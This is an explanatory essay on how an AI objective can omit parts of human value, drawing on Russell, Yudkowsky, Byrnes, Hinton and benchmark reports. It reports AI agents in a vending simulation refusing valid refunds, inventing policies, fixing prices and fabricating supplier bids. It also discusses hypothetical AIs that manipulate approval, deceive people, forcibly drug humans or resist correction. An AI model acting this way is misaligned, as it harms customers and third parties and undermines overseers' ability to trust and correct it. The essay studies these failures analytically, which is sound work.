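# Missing components of human value in a superhuman AI, and why a gap is hard to detect

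## What would it mean for an AI to lack part of human values?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. A system can fail at this entirely, by pursuing something nobody wants. It can also fail in part, by pursuing nearly everything people care about but giving no weight to one thing they would not willingly do without, such as other people's consent, variety, or whether someone who smiles is conscious. Partial failure is harder to notice because the system does well at most of what anyone would think to check.

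In his 2017 TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a story about a computerised personal assistant. Its owner is due to meet the secretary-general at 7:30 and has forgotten that he has a dinner the same evening. The assistant reminds him, but he can't just tell the secretary-general that he is too busy. The assistant has already resolved the clash by arranging a delay to the secretary-general's plane, and the two men will have lunch the next day instead. The delay frees the owner's evening but disrupts the evenings of the secretary-general and everyone else on the flight.

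The assistant went wrong by giving no weight to the other passengers' time when it compared ways to solve its owner's problem. It was not malicious, and it was capable enough to understand his diary and solve the problem.

### The vocabulary

A *value component* is something people care about for its own sake, and it can be present or absent independently of other components. The owner's evening is one, and the convenience of strangers is another. "For its own sake" matters because a shopkeeper who pays refunds only to keep customers coming back will stop paying them to tourists. An AI's *objective* is the function or standard by which it ranks outcomes. Some writers call this its value function.

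In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth formalizes these ideas with a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The model describes the state of the world with *n* numbers, one for each feature that affects how good things are, such as each person's wellbeing and perhaps the amount of beauty. *True utility* is a function *u* that takes in all *n* numbers and returns the value of the whole. Nobody can write this function down, so designers give the machine a *proxy*, a simplified objective *û*. A proxy that takes in only *k* of the numbers, with *k* smaller than *n*, is a *subset proxy*. It gives the same score to any two states of the world that differ only in the features it leaves out. For the assistant, a plane that leaves on time and a plane that sits on the runway are equally good, unless the difference affects the assistant's owner.

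Neth concedes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximisers, but the definitions apply to any system that consistently favours some outcomes over others.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system pushes the world towards the outcomes its objective ranks highest. If an assistant had the same objective but could only draft polite emails, it would have sent the secretary-general an apology, and nobody would have learned that its objective omitted just as much of human values.

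### A measured case

Researchers have observed something close to Russell's story in simulation. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. Twenty commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. They were instructed to maximise profit, and nobody told them to cut corners or forbade them to. Soltes judged that the best of them negotiated as well as a top business graduate. The agents also refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with their rivals. The simulation charged them for the computation they used to think, so agents went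 from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often unread.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a public benchmark built on the same idea. Customers in the simulation demand refunds, but the headline score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, so a customer's complaint counts only if it changes that balance. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record mean balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in a competitive run during which it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

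The score leaves out customers, but this does not establish that these models lack any concern for them. An agent may treat a simulated business as a game about money, and TechRepublic cautions that the result does not prove how the model would behave in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model in the same family joined price cartels less often than its predecessors, and earned less. The aim was still to maximise the money balance, so the difference in conduct must have come from the model.

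An employer who tells a human manager to raise profits rarely has to add that customers matter too. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how human and machine agents responded to requests to cheat, and found the machines far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These machines were asked to do something wrong, whereas the vending agents simply weren't told not to, so the two results are not quite evidence for the same thing. Both suggest that a designer cannot count on a machine to fill in what the instructions leave out, and a designer can write task-specific prohibitions only against offences they have already thought of.

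### Four faults that look alike

The statement that an AI "lacks" a value can describe any of four conditions.

1. The component is absent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with AI risk, imagines a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat, whose sentimental value played no part in its choice.
2. The component is present with the wrong weight. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* recounts another of Russell's imaginary robots, which abandons its family altogether to help impoverished people in Sudan.
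3. The component is defined wrongly. A machine built to produce happiness, with smiles and cheerful voices as its test of happiness, manufactures smiling dolls.
4. The AI understands the component and is not moved by it. An agent can explain exactly why a customer deserves a refund, and keeps the money.

The boundaries between these categories are less firm than a numbered list makes them look. In the cat example, the robot may have given sentimental value no weight or too little weight, and either error could lead to the same dinner. In a weighted sum, leaving a term out is even equivalent to multiplying it by zero. The distinction still matters for correcting the objective. Suppose true utility is αx + βy, where the weights α and β record how much *x* and *y* matter, and a designer who does not know the weights uses x + y. This is a *tradeoff proxy*, which includes every component but trades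 them off at the wrong rates. Better information about α and β would correct this proxy, but it would not correct an objective that omits *y*.

The smiling dolls come from a real proposal. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that designers train a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and posture, and then build a more intelligent one to bring about as much of it as possible. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) argues that vast numbers of cheap animatronics would score highest under that rule. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.) Soares pictures the possible outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are, and how much moral worth they have. Almost everything in human experience falls in the small region where such objects are people about two metres tall with full moral worth, so nobody building the recogniser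 would think to mention size or worth, and the objective would contain only the count. Seen this way, a wrong definition of a value is often missing a component of that value. Here, the definition of happiness omits the requirement that somebody be there to feel it.

The fourth condition differs from the others because greater intelligence does not fix it. Soares draws a parallel with people, who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but do not conclude that contraception is wrong. A machine could likewise understand what its designers intended without being motivated to pursue it. This possibility is especially relevant to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people value.

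An AI agent might refuse a customer's refund for any of four reasons. It may give the customer no weight, or give them some weight but less than it gives to avoiding the effort of thinking about the request. It may take fairness to mean following company policy, including a policy it has just made up. Or it may know what is fair and refuse anyway. The transcript of the refusal will not always be enough to tell which of these is true.

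### Where a component drops out

A component of human values is often left out before anyone builds the AI, because nobody thinks of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an office version of Russell's assistant, in which a well-meaning operator misconfigures a price-monitoring agent. The agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for every other user. The operator wanted prices and didn't consider the service's other users. Designers can't solve this problem just by thinking harder, because people cannot necessarily articulate their own values and needs, as Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

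Soares gives an engineering example of how far a solution can lie from what its designers expect. In work that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, an evolutionary algorithm was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation containing every feature that people thought relevant. On real hardware, it instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the designers had not excluded because they had not considered it.

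A designer may instead think of the component but have no way to measure it. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that many objective functions favour what is easy to measure over what captures human goals, and that a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates. His main example is predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers use records of past arrests, which reflect where the police have been at least as much as where crime occurs. The model therefore rates a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing as high-risk and sends more police there, who make more arrests. Everyone involved may have had fair treatment of the residents in mind at the start, but the data did not include a measure of it.

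Training is the last stage at which a component can be lost. Even if the designer has thought of it and written it down, the training examples may not convey it. In Soares's example, a training set correctly labels real cases of happy people as good and real cases of pointless suffering as bad. A system could still learn that what matters is human-shaped things proclaiming happiness, because the set contains no example of a doll that proclaims happiness and is labeled bad.

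Something similar may explain the vending machine results. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces passages from the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out how its Claude models should behave. Under the constitution, when the wishes of users or operators conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, a model should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people. It should consider how severe and reversible a harm is, whether it causes the harm directly, and whether those affected consented. The constitution therefore includes the component that the assistant in Russell's story lacks, yet Claude models have ignored refund complaints in pursuit of a money balance. This could be because of their training, the weight they give to simulated customers, or the profit instruction overriding the rest. The published results do not distinguish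 between these explanations.

### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

Another problem is that even a reasonable measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. This observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Neth illustrates it with a university department that uses the number of publications as its proxy for successful research. At first the target improves the research, because people finish their papers. Then time runs short, and members begin to submit variations on the same paper. The number of publications keeps rising while originality and significance, which it never measured, decline.

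Russell made a stronger claim about the things an objective leaves out. In a 2014 remark quoted by Neth and Soares, he considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables where the objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

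Time, money and materials are limited, so resources spent on an omitted variable could go toward something the objective rewards. An on-time departure would make the assistant's owner lose his evening, so the assistant gives it up, and would give up ten as readily as one. The word "often" is important because an omitted variable that doesn't compete for resources may be left alone. The theorems that make the remark precise also hold only under stated conditions.

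### Whose values?

All of this assumes that "human values" exist, which is open to dispute. LaCroix argues that if the phrase means preferences that all individuals share, there are effectively none, because people value conflicting things. Values that everyone can accept, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to serve as a machine's objective. He thinks the proper questions are whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this. Russell's assistant is very well aligned with its owner and badly aligned with the passengers. LaCroix expects the most consequential failures in cases like this, where the people a system affects are different from the people it serves. People also change their minds, so a list of values that satisfied everyone today might not satisfy them in thirty years.

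The objection is strong against anyone who proposes to install the correct values in a machine, but weaker against the idea that an AI could lack part of human values. Neth points out that the model does not depend on a single true utility function, and that one of his arguments needs only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, which may be incomplete. Different people can therefore substitute their own orderings for *u* and ask whether a given omission makes the outcome worse. They will disagree about some components. For example, if an AI gave no weight to the observance of a particular religion, believers would call that a gap and others might not.

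People will hardly be divided over other components. They disagree about how far a stranger's time should give way to a friend's dinner, but few think the stranger's time should count for nothing, and people who argue about what happiness is generally don't think a doll has it. Even the assistant's owner has reason to object to what it did, because he takes flights too and other people's assistants could do the same to him.

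## Which parts might be missing, and what would follow from each gap?

Imagining a mind that lacks only one component of human value can help identify the components that hardly anyone would give up. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) described three minds that contain almost the whole specification of human value. One lacks boredom, one does not care whether its feelings correspond to anything real, and one gives no weight to conscious experience. He used them to argue that a single omission can ruin the whole future, but each gap is also worth examining separately. Because they are thought experiments, they can help show what would follow from an omission, but not how likely any real AI is to have it.

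### Variety

Boredom stops people from doing one enjoyable thing forever, but it is selective. Nobody tires of breathing or of the laws of physics staying the same, whereas most people would tire of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers for years, even if a few pixels changed shade each time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people want steady novelty at a middle level, where there is still something to learn. They are content for the processes beneath that level to repeat, and for their largest commitments, such as thinking or caring about others, to stay the same.

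The mind without boredom finds a single, highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Suppose an objective gives each moment a score v(e) that depends only on the experience *e* in that moment, and adds up the scores over *T* moments. The total, v(e₁) + v(e₂) + … + v(e_T), is greatest when every moment contains whichever experience scores highest, so the best possible future by this measure is that experience repeated *T* times. For people, the value of an experience depends on what they have already done. An objective of this form can't capture that dependence, however much *v* is refined.

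A capable AI without a human sense of boredom would still try new things, but only as a means of finding better options. Any agent that learns from experience has to divide its time between using the best option it knows and exploring others that might be better, and one that never explored would do badly. It would stop exploring, though, once it no longer expected to gain from it. For example, suppose an agent's favourite meal scores 90, and an untried meal has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring 95 and otherwise scores 50. If the new meal is better, the agent gains 5 points at every meal from then on, and if not, it loses 40 points once. With *N* meals left, the expected gain from trying it is 0.05*N* − 39.6, which is positive only when *N* is greater than 792. An agent with a long future would try a great many dishes, but eventually no remaining dish would be promising enough, and it would eat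 its favourite at every meal. Someone who values variety for its own sake would sometimes choose a slightly worse meal because it was different.

This is essentially Yudkowsky's answer. He expects most agents that maximise an objective to explore only as much as is efficient, then spend most of their time on the best option they have found so far. No conscious being has to do the exploring, either. He imagines an alien civilisation that plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over, while unconscious machines search for a better one.

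Boredom may well have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but it did so crudely, by making repetition unpleasant whether or not there was anything left to find. A machine that can calculate when exploration is worthwhile doesn't need the unpleasantness. This is a reply to the evolutionary version of the objection, which holds that boredom must be useful, or humans would not have it, and so minds without it would be at a disadvantage.

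A better doubt is about how much variety people want. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that plenty of people are happy to win in the same way year after year, or to play Mario Kart thousands of times, and that others seek novelty mainly for status. One reply was that devoted players notice small differences that onlookers miss. If so, it is hard to decide what counts as the same experience. An AI with too fine a standard would accept a new pixel shade as a new experience, and one with too coarse a standard might not let anyone play a game long enough to get good at it. This is a reason to expect an AI to value variety but define it badly, as the machine that made smiling dolls did with happiness. It gives us little reason to think an AI would come to value variety on its own.

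### Real achievements, and someone to enjoy them

An AI instructed to prevent boredom could do so without providing any variety, by removing people's capacity for boredom or giving them a false sense of novelty. The mind in Yudkowsky's next example gives itself that false sense. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.

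People's feelings of success are normally about something outside themselves. Someone who is glad to have helped a friend wants the friend to be better off, and if they learned that the help was imaginary, having felt glad would not console them. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point with his experience machine, a hypothetical device that gives its user any experience they like while they float in a tank. An AI that looked after people and judged outcomes only by their feelings would have a reason to build such a machine, since it is usually easier to convince someone that their illness has gone than to cure it.

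Intelligence alone would not lead a system to correct an objective that values the feeling of discovery even when nothing has been discovered. To judge the feeling worthless, the system would need a different standard from the one it has, by which the feeling is valuable. A capable AI would also need accurate beliefs about whatever affects its ability to act, since one that deluded itself about its power supply would not last long. But it could meet that need and still deceive everyone in its care about whether their friends exist. Hedonists, who think that only the quality of experience matters in itself, would object more fundamentally that such an AI lacks nothing, provided the deception never causes distress.

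In Yudkowsky's remaining case, an unconscious optimiser makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, in a universe that, without a witness, "might as well not be". He was less sure of this case than of the others because, he wrote, consciousness still confused him and he did not quite know whether such an optimiser was possible. If making real discoveries requires consciousness, there would always be at least one witness to them.

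That would help less than it seems to, because being conscious and valuing consciousness are different properties. A conscious AI might give no weight to anyone's experience, including its own, and could replace the whole human population with unconscious machines that did the same work better. An unconscious AI could protect conscious beings very well if its objective included them. But designers have no accepted test for consciousness to put in the objective, and using a stand-in such as smiling would produce the dolls again.

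### Sympathy and the wish for approval

Yudkowsky drew up a short list of human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future, though he called the exercise a fool's errand because people don't notice all the small adjustments in their own moral categories. The list included boredom, consciousness and sympathy. He thought people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities.

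Sympathy makes another person's suffering a reason to act. Without it, people matter to an agent only if they are useful or in the way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social motives, expects future systems to lack sympathy if they are trained mainly by reinforcement learning, where a program learns whatever behaviour earns reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that such systems will treat humans as a resource to manipulate, like any other complicated mechanism around them. Copying human sympathy into them would not fully solve the problem. Byrnes attributes sympathy to a hypothetical brain circuit that also produces spite, and a person upset by someone else's distress can relieve the feeling by looking away instead of helping.

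Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, gives a larger role to the desire for approval. On his account, the brain rewards people for a few dozen things, including eating when hungry and having the good opinion of others. People feel good when a friend is pleased with what they are doing and bad when the friend is displeased, even if the friend is absent and they only imagine the reaction. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day. It would explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching, take pride in doing so and shun those who don't. Even someone saving up for a car, he suggests, feels proud of the plan straight away, so they are not only enduring hardship for a reward in three months.

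He thinks ordinary rewards for good behaviour don't have this effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, the robot should come to want to be noticed following rules, and it could still break them in private. Human approval works differently because the brain's reward responds to thoughts as well as conduct. Someone planning a theft can picture a friend's reaction and feel ashamed before taking anything.

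Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people have an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce norms, and he expects that none of the advanced AIs he has in mind will have one by default. Institutions depend heavily on that majority. Someone who has a burglar alarm fitted trusts the installer, the installer's company and whoever vouches for the company. Courts work because most judges would refuse a bribe even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. If agents obeyed rules only when it benefited them, each of these arrangements would need a safeguard, and so would whoever ran the safeguards. Such agents would also have little reason to welcome correction. People often admire those who change their minds, but an agent that simply wants some outcome can work out that it will get less of that outcome if it stops wanting it.

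His prediction depends on how developers build the AI. Language models learn by imitating people, and Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behaviour that approval produces in humans. He takes no position on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't think they will lead to human-level general intelligence. Reinforcement learners would have the motive only if programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody knows how. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he still described finding code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem.

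One reader doubted that a wish for approval would be a safe motive even if programmers could install it. People cannot edit their own minds and find it hard to fool everyone for long, so most of them have to earn approval. An AI might alter the part of itself that imagines other people's reactions, or find clever ways to trick people into approving. Byrnes replied that he has strong concerns of the same kind. Another reader said they had replaced the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character of their choosing, and had begun to feel proud of selfish acts. This is a single unverified anecdote, but it fits the theory well, because a wish for approval transmits the values of whoever the agent admires, even when those values are bad.

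Other critics think Byrnes is too quick to assume that the motive will be absent. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that AIs can acquire impressive abilities either by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve their goals, and that only the search can take them far beyond human knowledge. A commenter answered that humans invent new things without becoming ruthless, and asked why an AI could not learn that process from them, social instincts included. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models in a sealed box, making discoveries for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argued that something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and that the influence of the original human data would fade as selection went on. Their disagreement is about whether imitated motives persist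 when a system learns mostly from its own successes, and neither could cite a real example of such a system.

### Maternal care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care for people whether or not they have earned its approval, as a mother cares for a baby who has done nothing to impress her. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into their models. He argued that any intelligent agent will soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, and that people cannot expect to dominate systems much cleverer than they are. A mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one.

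Hinton said of an AI without this motive, "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) also quotes this remark. Hinton added at a later event, described in University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, that a maternal AI would protect people from other systems that did not care about them.

According to Zhao (2025), who interviewed him, Hinton also expects that even an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts, just as most mothers would not switch theirs off to make life easier. This is plausible, because an agent that cares about a child will judge whether to stop caring by what would then happen to the child. But the agent would protect any other value it already has for the same reason, including a faulty version of care, so the argument is reassuring only if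 the developers get the instinct right at the start.

Hinton admits he doesn't know how to do this. In a critique reported by TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objected that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This counts against copying the instinct, though not obviously against building something with the same effect.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, attempted the latter in a very small simulated world. A few people become thirsty and ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. A neural network can bring the water, replace it, or earn reward by working on its own task. Balogh first proves that if neither the network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the thirsty person, changing which outcomes count as harmful does not change what the network learns. Care therefore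 has to come from outside the network's own objective. This is another case of the subset proxy, and the proof shows that more training on the same objective cannot fix it.

Balogh therefore has a "mother" network teach a "child" network a separate measure of how acceptable each action is for the person affected. This measure accounts for later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two time steps remain, continuing with its own task does no immediate harm but leaves the network too little time to help safely, so the only acceptable action is to replace the water. The measure then acts as a veto on unacceptable actions. Scaling down the value of harmful actions would not be enough, because a large enough reward for the network's own task could still outweigh concern for the person. With the veto in place and protected from later learning, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm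 in 486 test episodes.

This world contains only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother. He also has no general result on whether a network able to remove its veto would choose to keep it. That choice is the part of Hinton's proposal that matters most once an AI is more powerful than the people it looks after.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, objects to the proposal even if it works. Egan reports that she told CNN motherhood was the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The proposal would put people in the position of a baby, who has little of either.

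### Consent and the limits of authority

A good parent gradually gives up control. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves, and does not aim at a predetermined result. He also cites the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often override what someone wants in the moment for that person's own good. A powerful AI could take this too far and spoil people into passivity. Russell calls this danger enfeeblement, and compares the people affected to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks they would lose know-how, and also that people who never had to commit to an uncertain project, or settle an arrangement with each other, might eventually find that not much mattered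 to them.

Rousse treats care as morally neutral, since drug cartels also care about their operations. He considers care ethical only if it respects constraints such as autonomy and non-domination. Consent is one of the ordinary ways people enforce these constraints on each other, and it allows someone to refuse a thing that would be good for them. A surgeon who is certain, and right, that an operation would help still has no authority to perform it on a competent patient who refuses.

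An AI could have plenty of sympathy and still lack respect for the limits of authority. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that starts from the innocuous idea that it is good if the human is happy. Under powerful optimisation, the AI searches for whatever makes happiness most probable, and forcibly drugging the human is a strong candidate. More concern for human happiness would only make such an AI more determined. The limits of authority also protect people other than the AI's owner. The owner of Russell's assistant might have been delighted with the delayed plane, but he had no right to agree to the delay on behalf of the passengers.

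Consent is awkward to write into an objective because it concerns how an outcome comes about. Two patients may leave hospital in identical health when only one agreed to the treatment, and a function that scores their final condition would give both the same score. A designer could score agreement as well, but then the AI would gain by producing agreement, whether through honest explanation, relentless persuasion or threats. Byrnes expects a rule against lying to degrade similarly into a rule against getting caught.

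Respect for consent might come along with other motives. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says normal people have the intuition that if the creatures we are trying to help really dislike our way of helping, we should try another. Byrnes attributes this intuition to the wish for approval. Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which would do only what their supervisors would want. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, warns that this is much harder than it sounds. Even a successful agent of this kind would respect outsiders only as far as its supervisors wanted it to.

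An AI might also ask permission because it depends on people for money, electricity and access to other systems, and could lose their cooperation if it acted without their agreement. As with exploration, an AI that asks only as a means to something else will stop when asking is no longer useful, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

Some people will doubt that consent is a separate component. Parents have unwilling children vaccinated and doctors operate on unconscious patients, which suggests that consent may matter mainly because it tends to protect people's welfare. On that view, an AI should usually ask, since people know things about their own lives that it doesn't. But when the AI did know better, there would be nothing wrong with overruling them. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable is treating consent as valuable for its own sake.

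| Component | Likely result if a powerful AI lacked it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | One optimised experience, repeated for ever | Capable agents must explore, though only while exploring pays |
| Feelings that refer to real things | People feel loved or successful when they are not | Hedonists would not count this as a loss |
| Conscious experience | Real achievements with nobody there to enjoy them | Anything able to make discoveries may have to be conscious |
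| Sympathy | People matter only as resources or obstacles | AIs that learn from people may acquire it |
| Wish for approval | Agents follow norms only when it pays | Language models show something like it already, and an AI that had it might game it |
| Maternal care | The AI replaces people when they get in its way | Nobody knows how to build it, and it could leave people dependent |
| Respect for consent and the limits of authority | The AI imposes benefits by force, or at the expense of outsiders | It may follow from approval, or matter only as a means to welfare |

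## Why can nobody write the complete list of human values?

The components in the table are only a sample, and a cautious designer would want the rest before giving an AI an objective. Philosophers have proposed such lists since antiquity. The hedonists' list is the shortest and contains only pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), hedonism has had supporters since Epicurus, but most philosophers who have written on the question think other things are good in themselves too.

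In 1973 William Frankena published one of the most comprehensive lists of human values. It has 18 entries, or nearly 40 if each noun counts separately. It runs from life, consciousness and activity to good reputation, honour and esteem, and includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, security, and adventure and novelty. Yudkowsky reproduced it in 2016 in *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, for readers of the online forum LessWrong.

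A designer who worked from Frankena's list would have thought of several components that the imaginary minds lacked, including consciousness, novelty and the good opinion of others. The list doesn't name consent, though one could read it into "freedom". One entry includes "experiences of achievement", which Nozick's machine could supply. Frankena also wrote "etc." twice, and a programmer would have to spell out what a human reader can guess from it.

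W. D. Ross, another twentieth-century philosopher, listed duties instead of goods. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) gives seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, repaying kindness, distributing happiness according to merit, promoting the good of others, improving one's own character, and not harming people. Each duty always carries some moral weight, but none always outranks the others. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross wrote that he would not hesitate to keep a promise even if helping someone to whom he had promised nothing would do exactly as much good. A machine that scored only the resulting good would rate the two actions equally.

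Frankena's list omits promises, amends and gratitude, perhaps because he was listing things worth having and these depend on what people did earlier. Ross's list has no entry for beauty, freedom or novelty. He could include them under the duty to promote the good of others, but an AI can act on that duty only if it knows what is good for people, and for that it would need something like Frankena's list.

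Ross thought that any mature person who reflected on his duties would recognise them, but he did not claim that his list was complete. His contemporary G. E. Moore tested whether something was good by imagining it existing on its own and asking whether its existence would be good. He used this test against hedonism, arguing that it was absurd to think a world containing only pleasure could be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. Ross's reflection and Moore's test can assess a possible value only after somebody has thought of it. Moore's test is also hard to apply to variety, because an experience is new only in relation to earlier ones. He could have imagined a whole varied life in isolation, but he would have had to think of variety first.

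### Why the lists stay open

One difficulty is that people disagree about which values need their own entry. Some philosophers believe that the highest good is communion with God. Frankena left this off his list because he thought "knowledge" and "love" already covered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also omitted wilderness and animal species, which some people now value for their own sake, though he might have said that existing entries covered these too. Such disagreements may do little harm among people. But a machine that pursued "love" as its designers had defined it might give no weight to worship, and the designers could still say that their list included it.

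People also discover some of their values only when somebody violates them. If you ask a host what makes a good dinner party, she will probably mention the food, the guests and the conversation. She is unlikely to add that nobody should secretly record the evening. If she later learns that a guest did, she will be angry, and she will feel that she cared about this all along, even though nothing had drawn her attention to it before.

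Asking someone harder questions might not help much, because people report their own motives badly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) collects psychological evidence for this. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed men photographs of two women for a few seconds and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one, and asked for his reasons. Very few men noticed the switch. The rest readily explained a choice they had not made, saying for example that they liked the woman's smile when they had picked a woman who looked solemn.

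In a similar case, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge, an answer produced by his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, or simply feeling clean, changed people's moral judgements. These experiments deserve less weight because psychologists have since had trouble repeating many findings of this type.

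The photograph experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they made a particular choice, but not that they are wrong about the main headings of a list of values. The men knew they were judging attractiveness but could not report which features of a face had attracted them. An introspective list is therefore more likely to omit details than to omit honesty or friendship. Missing details would still be a serious problem for a machine, because the difference between a happy person and a smiling doll is also a detail under the heading of happiness.

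People's desires also conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake and also wishes she didn't. Whoever writes down Mary's values has to decide whether cake is one of them. Brain research suggests a partial explanation. One system repeats whatever brought rewards in the past, while another works out the consequences of an action, and both influence what a person does. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the second system may contain something more consistent, which people would endorse if they understood themselves better. That would remove some contradictions from the list, but somebody would still have to read the values out of a brain.

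New technology adds choices that earlier authors had no reason to consider. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that must get its users' approval before any action with serious consequences. As it becomes part of their daily lives, it learns to build emotional rapport, because trusting users are easier to help. They begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still obtains explicit approval, but it has influenced the judgement that approval was supposed to express. Spizzirri calls this a new ethical category, which seems overstated, since courts have long set aside agreements obtained by exploiting someone's trust. Still, an engineer who defined consent as a click on "approve" would have missed this problem.

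AI may also change the values themselves. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) suggests that living with AI systems could gradually make people more willing to let machines act for themselves. The systems would then have changed the standard by which people judge them. Some surprises, though, come from missing facts rather than missing values. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction appears later. Everyone already valued preventing disease, but the designers lacked a fact about the world that a longer list of values would not have supplied.

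### When a whole society overlooks something

If one person forgets a value, other people can point it out, unless they have overlooked it too. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that entire societies share such oversights, and that present-day Western societies are probably committing some large and serious wrong without knowing it, as nearly every earlier society did. Two thousand years ago the Romans considered themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they also crucified people and kept slaves, and they could not see how much they still had to change.

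In the Roman example, a philosopher could well have listed freedom as a value, because Roman citizens prized their own. His mistake would have been about whose freedom mattered, so this is not quite a case of a value missing from a list. An AI could have followed every item on his list and still kept people enslaved.

Williams also argues from probability. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as the way their country treats prisoners or the foreign poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. They are probably not fully independent, because the same upbringing shaped them all, and if they were always all right or all wrong together, the chance would be 95%. Williams considers 46% generous because he thinks there are far more than 15 ways to go wrong, and some are opposite errors,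 such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, so avoiding one brings a society closer to the other.

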